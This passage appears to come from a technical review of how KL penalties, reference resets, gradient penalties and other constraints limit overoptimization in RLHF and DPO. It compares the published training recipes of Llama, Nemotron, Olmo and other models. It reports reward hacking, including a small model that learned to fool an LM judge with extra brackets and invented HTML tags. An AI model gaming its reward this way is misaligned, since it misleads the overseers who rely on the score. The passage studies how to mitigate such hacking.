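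*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this prediction in training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries with GRPO in two runs, one at β = 0.3 with the reference policy reset every 200 steps and one at β = 0.06 with no resets. By step 1,200, when the theory predicts roughly equal policies, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

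The gold reward model also judged each trained model's summaries against reference summaries, with the following win rates.

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

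Resets helped GRPO a lot on three of the four models but gave DPO no consistent gain, so the GRPO result isn't evidence for TR-DPO.

### Flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain from resets to the flatness of the region where each stage ends. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They argue that a sharp peak in the proxy reward is often an error. Two nearly identical answers should have similar true rewards, so a large gap between their proxy rewards suggests an error.

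They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose the proxy rewards of two similar answers differ by more than K, while the true rewards can differ by at most D, which is smaller than K. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on that pair then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(D)\big)^2$$

With K = 2 and D = 0.5, this is 0.13. The more often a policy produces such pairs, the less accurate the reward model is on that policy's answers.

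To check the connection, they tried 32 random changes to the weights and used the largest fall in reward as the measure of sharpness. After each reset, the gradient was large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient kept shrinking, as did the sharpness and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers. The next stage then started from a policy whose answers the reward model judged more accurately. In a separate test, longer stages gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, as the explanation predicts, but took many more training steps.

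This differs from the argument for TR-DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues move the reference to make the loss steep again, whereas Ackermann and colleagues want each stage to last until the gradient is small, which soft updates after every step prevent. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that resets don't help DPO because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

If flatness is what matters, a direct penalty on the size of the gradient should help even without a reference policy. An experiment on Qwen2.5 3B used such a penalty with no KL term, and GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference labels and judged the answers. The win rate was 44.2% with no regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with KL and resets, and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. Resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty in this case.

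In another experiment, a small language model judged Qwen2.5 1.5B's solutions to school arithmetic problems. Training without regularization reduced Qwen's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a smaller model also trained without regularization, Ackermann and colleagues saw extra brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. The 1.5B model reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

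Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy reward can be flat and wrong. If a reward model overrates every empty pleasantry by about the same amount, changing a few words barely changes the score, so a policy that writes only pleasantries may sit at a flat optimum. The theory also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while language consists of discrete tokens.

### Equal distances, unequal quality

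In the three-summary example, a KL limit of 0.94 nats would permit two policies that have the same KL, 0.94, but different true quality. The policy that always gives the good summary B has a true quality of 1. The RLHF optimum at β = 0.65 gives the empty summary 29% of the time and has a true quality of 0.24.

The experiments with moving references suggest that real training methods can differ in the same way. At a high KL, a policy trained with TR-DPO could still be improving while one trained with DPO was getting worse. A KL limit chosen for the DPO run would have stopped the TR-DPO run too early. But a moving reference weakens the guarantee that the optimum's KL is at most the gain in mean reward divided by β. After k completed stages, this bound is k times as high for the same gain, so it grows with every reset.

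A drop in the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers is a more direct warning sign. Ackermann and colleagues measured this accuracy by sampling new pairs from the policy, labelling them with the gold model and computing the training reward model's loss on those labels. With a strong gradient penalty, the loss fell below its value at the start of training. Developers have no gold model, so they would need people or a trusted judge to label new pairs from time to time.

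## What the training recipes of released models show

Developers who release a model must choose one set of constraints, and some publish their settings and the failures that led to them. In preference training, Meta and Nvidia kept an explicit constraint by including a supervised loss on the chosen answers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its data and code, instead relied on the learning rate and the amount of training. Many recent recipes use no KL penalty for reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

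### Rejection sampling in Llama 2

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only rejection sampling, a procedure much like RAFT, until the fourth version of its Llama 2 chat model. It generated answers only with the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on them.

The third version trained only on answers from the second. It was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming verse. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set and saw considerable improvement, though it published no figures. Each version had started again from the base model, so changes to the weights didn't accumulate from one version to the next. Restarting couldn't prevent the loss of skills, because the training answers still came from the latest model and shared its weaknesses, but adding older answers limited the drift that came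 through the data.

When Meta later added PPO after rejection sampling, it included a KL penalty to stabilize training and reduce reward hacking. The coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If the rescaled rewards had a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient of 0.005 was a loose limit, because a KL divergence of 200 nats would lower the reward by only one standard deviation. Meta also stopped training early, after 200 to 400 iterations, based on evaluations with held-out prompts.

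Meta checked for overoptimization with a second reward model trained on public data. The two reward models didn't diverge, perhaps because Meta kept updating its models between rounds. Still, the chat model's win rate against ChatGPT was lower when GPT-4 judged the answers than when Meta's own reward model did, though GPT-4 still put it above 60%.

### The supervised term in Llama 3 and its successors

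For Llama 3, Meta switched to DPO, which needed less compute than PPO and did better on instruction following. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta collected new human preferences, drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest model and kept the best. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other data, then ran DPO on the result. If Meta used the newly fine-tuned model as the reference policy, as is usual, the reference changed every round.

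Meta ran DPO on only the newest preference data, so the pairs resembled what the current policy would write. It also discarded pairs whose answers annotators had rated as close in quality, which may have removed some of the pairs of similar answers that cause likelihood displacement.

Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. It added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to preserve the format of answers and keep the chosen answers from becoming less probable. It also removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, from the loss. When these tokens were included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because the markers appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO trains the model to make them both more and less probable. These effects may not cancel, because the markers follow different text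 in each answer.

The weight of 0.2 is hard to interpret because Meta gives no formula for its supervised term. Meta calls the term similar to the one from Pang and colleagues, which divides by answer length. Answers in Meta's preference data averaged 284 tokens. For an answer of that length, with β at 0.1, the supervised push at the start of training would be four times DPO's if Meta didn't divide by length, and about 1.4% of DPO's if it did.

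The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a Chinese model series trained with the same β and SFT weight as Meta's models, and with similar masking. It calls the SFT term crucial for performance. It cites Pang and colleagues for the term and Meta for the masking, so it is hardly independent evidence for an SFT weight of 0.2. The learning rate was a twentieth of Meta's.

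Nvidia also combined DPO with an SFT term, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen answers, so that the SFT term wouldn't teach poor ones. Nvidia then ran three rounds of reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which it introduced to prevent overfitting. RPO trains the gap between two implicit rewards to match the gap between the reward model's scores. If the scores are 3.0 and 2.8, RPO trains toward a small gap, whereas DPO keeps widening it. Like IPO's fixed margin, this target limits the gap but doesn't constrain the pair's combined probability. Nvidia kept an SFT term in RPO too, with a weight of only 0.00001.

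*Bielik v3 Small* (2025), on a Polish model, reports using DPO-Positive with a penalty weight of 2.5. When the penalty applies, the loss pushes the preferred response's log-probability up 3.5 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected response's down.

A supervised term can also protect abilities that preference data don't exercise. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that preference training made ChatGLM lose some of its earlier skills, and attributes the loss to the difference between the supervised and RLHF data. To counter this, the developers added a next-token loss on the supervised data, alongside the KL constraint. Meta had done something similar for Llama 2 by bringing back older answers.

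### Why the printed β can mislead

Ai2 trained its first Olmo model using ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1, following settings from earlier work (*OLMo*, 2024). By *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 had raised β to 5. The table compares the settings developers report for their preference training.

| Model | Loss | β | SFT weight | Learning rate | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | DPO | 0.1 | none stated | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 passes |
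| Nemotron-4 340B | RPO | tuned between 0.001 and 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 rounds |
| Llama 3 | DPO | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 6 rounds |
| Bielik v3 Small | DPO-Positive | 0.1 | none stated | not stated | 1,800 steps |
| TeleChat | DPO | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 pass |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | length-normalized DPO | 5 | none | 10⁻⁶ | 1 pass, 260,000 pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | length-normalized DPO | 5 | none | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 pass, 150,000 pairs |

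The β values of 5 and 0.1 apply to different losses, so the first isn't fifty times stricter than the second. Standard DPO sums the log ratios of all the tokens in an answer, whereas Ai2 divides that sum by the answer's length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction when it retrains an earlier Ai2 model with a β of 5.

For two answers of 200 tokens each, Ai2's loss assigns a 95% probability to the answer labelled as preferred once the answers' total log ratios differ by 118 nats. Standard DPO with a β of 0.1 reaches 95% at 29 nats, so Ai2's loss restrains the policy less. For reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, the difference needed under Ai2's loss rises to about 5,900 nats.

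### Stopping early instead of imitating

Because the loss restrained the model so little, Ai2 had to limit training in other ways. It tried different learning rates and dataset sizes and kept the combination that did best on its development benchmarks. Scores for chat quality and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and more data either didn't help or did harm. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising at that point, so the final amount of data was a compromise between skills.

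The learning rates also differ greatly. Summed over all training steps, the learning rate is about 0.001 for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and 0.00005 for Olmo 3 Think 7B. With Adam, the Think model's weights could therefore move only about a twentieth as far.

Ai2 had good reason not to add an SFT term for the reasoning model. The chosen answers came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and the rejected ones from the very weak Qwen3 0.6B. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone lowered the model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ai2 thinks the chosen answers were worse than those the model had already learned from, though still much better than the rejected ones. An SFT term would have pulled the model towards the chosen answers, although Ai2 doesn't report trying one with a small weight. *GroupDPO* (2026) did use an SFT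 weight of 1 on Olmo 3 models, but took the chosen answers from the highest-reward samples.

The contrast between the chosen and rejected answers mattered too. For the Instruct model, Ai2 updated an older pipeline with better judges and stronger models to write the answers, but the new data did no better than the old (an average of 55.4, against 55.5 for the old data). Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. This fits the evidence that similar pairs give DPO a poor update direction, but Ai2 doesn't report whether the chosen answers lost probability.

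Length was another problem. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by more than about 540 tokens, and models trained on such pairs became wordy. Ai2 therefore kept a chat pair only if its two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model did worse on mathematics at first but better after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also tended to become unstable sooner when it started from the wordier model.

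### Dropping the KL penalty when answers are checkable

Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) follows DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. For this stage, Ai2 used PPO with a KL penalty, setting its coefficient to 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On ordinary preferences, Ai2 had found that PPO scored about the same as DPO but needed 14 times the computing time. Its next models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), followed the same sequence of training stages.

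Ai2 trains Olmo 3 without a KL penalty in this last stage. It says removing the penalty allows freer updates and doesn't lead to overoptimization or instability, and it cites several earlier recipes that did the same, including DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement learning method. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also follows DAPO in omitting the penalty, as part of a setup it describes as the most common in recent work.

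The practice isn't universal. Bielik's developers kept a coefficient of 0.001 to keep updates stable, and *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a Hebrew model, lists a coefficient of 0.01.

A reliable reward removes much of the reason for the penalty, because a correct solution stays correct however far the policy moves, whereas a learned reward model becomes less trustworthy. In the three-summary example, if a checker passed only B, training without a penalty would lead to the best policy, which always gives B.

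Meta found that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own programming answers didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the code and kept only the dialogues that passed every test, which gave it usable training data.

The penalty can also exceed the reward on long answers. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0, and the model starts out right 10% of the time. The always-correct policy closest to the starting model has a KL divergence from it of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.12 points, for a gain of 0.9. But if unrelated changes in wording add 0.01 nats per token, they add 100 nats over a trace of 10,000 tokens and increase the penalty by 5 points, more than the reward for any answer. Some implementations average the penalty over tokens, which makes it far smaller, so KL coefficients are as hard to compare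 as values of β.

### What limits training without the penalty

A checker verifies only part of what makes an answer good. When Ai2 trained a model only to follow checkable instructions, its chat scores fell as its instruction-following scores rose. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat avoided this trade-off. Compared with training on a single area, the mixture gave lower training rewards in that area but similar or better benchmark results. Ai2's finding that the KL penalty is unnecessary therefore depends on its choice of data.

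Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, reported in its *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) that reasoning helped its recommendation model when reinforcement learning covered one domain at a time, but not when it mixed several. The company trains on each domain separately and then combines the results. Rejection sampling is one of the two methods it uses to combine them.

Even with mixed data, Ai2's models lost some chat quality. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9, but its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 69.7% to 59.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell by 2.4 points. A language model judged the chat answers during training, so part of the reward was not checkable. Ai2 published no matching run with a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether the penalty would have prevented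 the decline.

Training recipes that drop the KL penalty still use other limits. Olmo 3 clips each update, though KL from the reference policy still grew gradually during training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs on an Nvidia model with no KL term. The runs used clipped importance weights and trained only small added matrices, which restrict the directions in which the model can change. Some runs also adjusted the reward, for example to discourage overlong answers. Wang and colleagues, whose method adds a bonus to a learned reward, don't penalize KL either, but they measure it to decide how large an error in the reward to guard against.

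### How much a recipe can prove

A published recipe shows that a combination of settings produced a usable model, but rarely which setting mattered. Between OLMo and Olmo 3, for example, Ai2 changed β, the form of the loss, the number of passes, the learning rate and the preference data, so comparing the two recipes can't isolate the effect of any one change. Reported failures are often more informative, because a developer who saw abrupt endings or lost rhymes had a specific problem to fix. Even then, the developer may say that the fix worked without giving numbers, as with TeleChat's SFT term and Llama 2's reuse of older answers.

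Reported settings can also differ from what was used in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on health questions scored by a language model. Its logs list a KL coefficient of 0.1, but the paper explains that this coefficient never entered the objective, so the runs had no KL penalty. Few reports are this careful, and a reader who saw only the configuration file would have counted these runs as evidence for the penalty.

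Ranking methods are the least documented. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the literature gives few details of rejection sampling, including how developers choose prompts and reward models. Most developers describe only the run they released, so a constraint that failed in abandoned runs may go unreported. Ai2 is unusual in publishing experiments that didn't work. The companies behind the strongest closed models disclose little about any of these settings, and their choices could differ from all those in the table.
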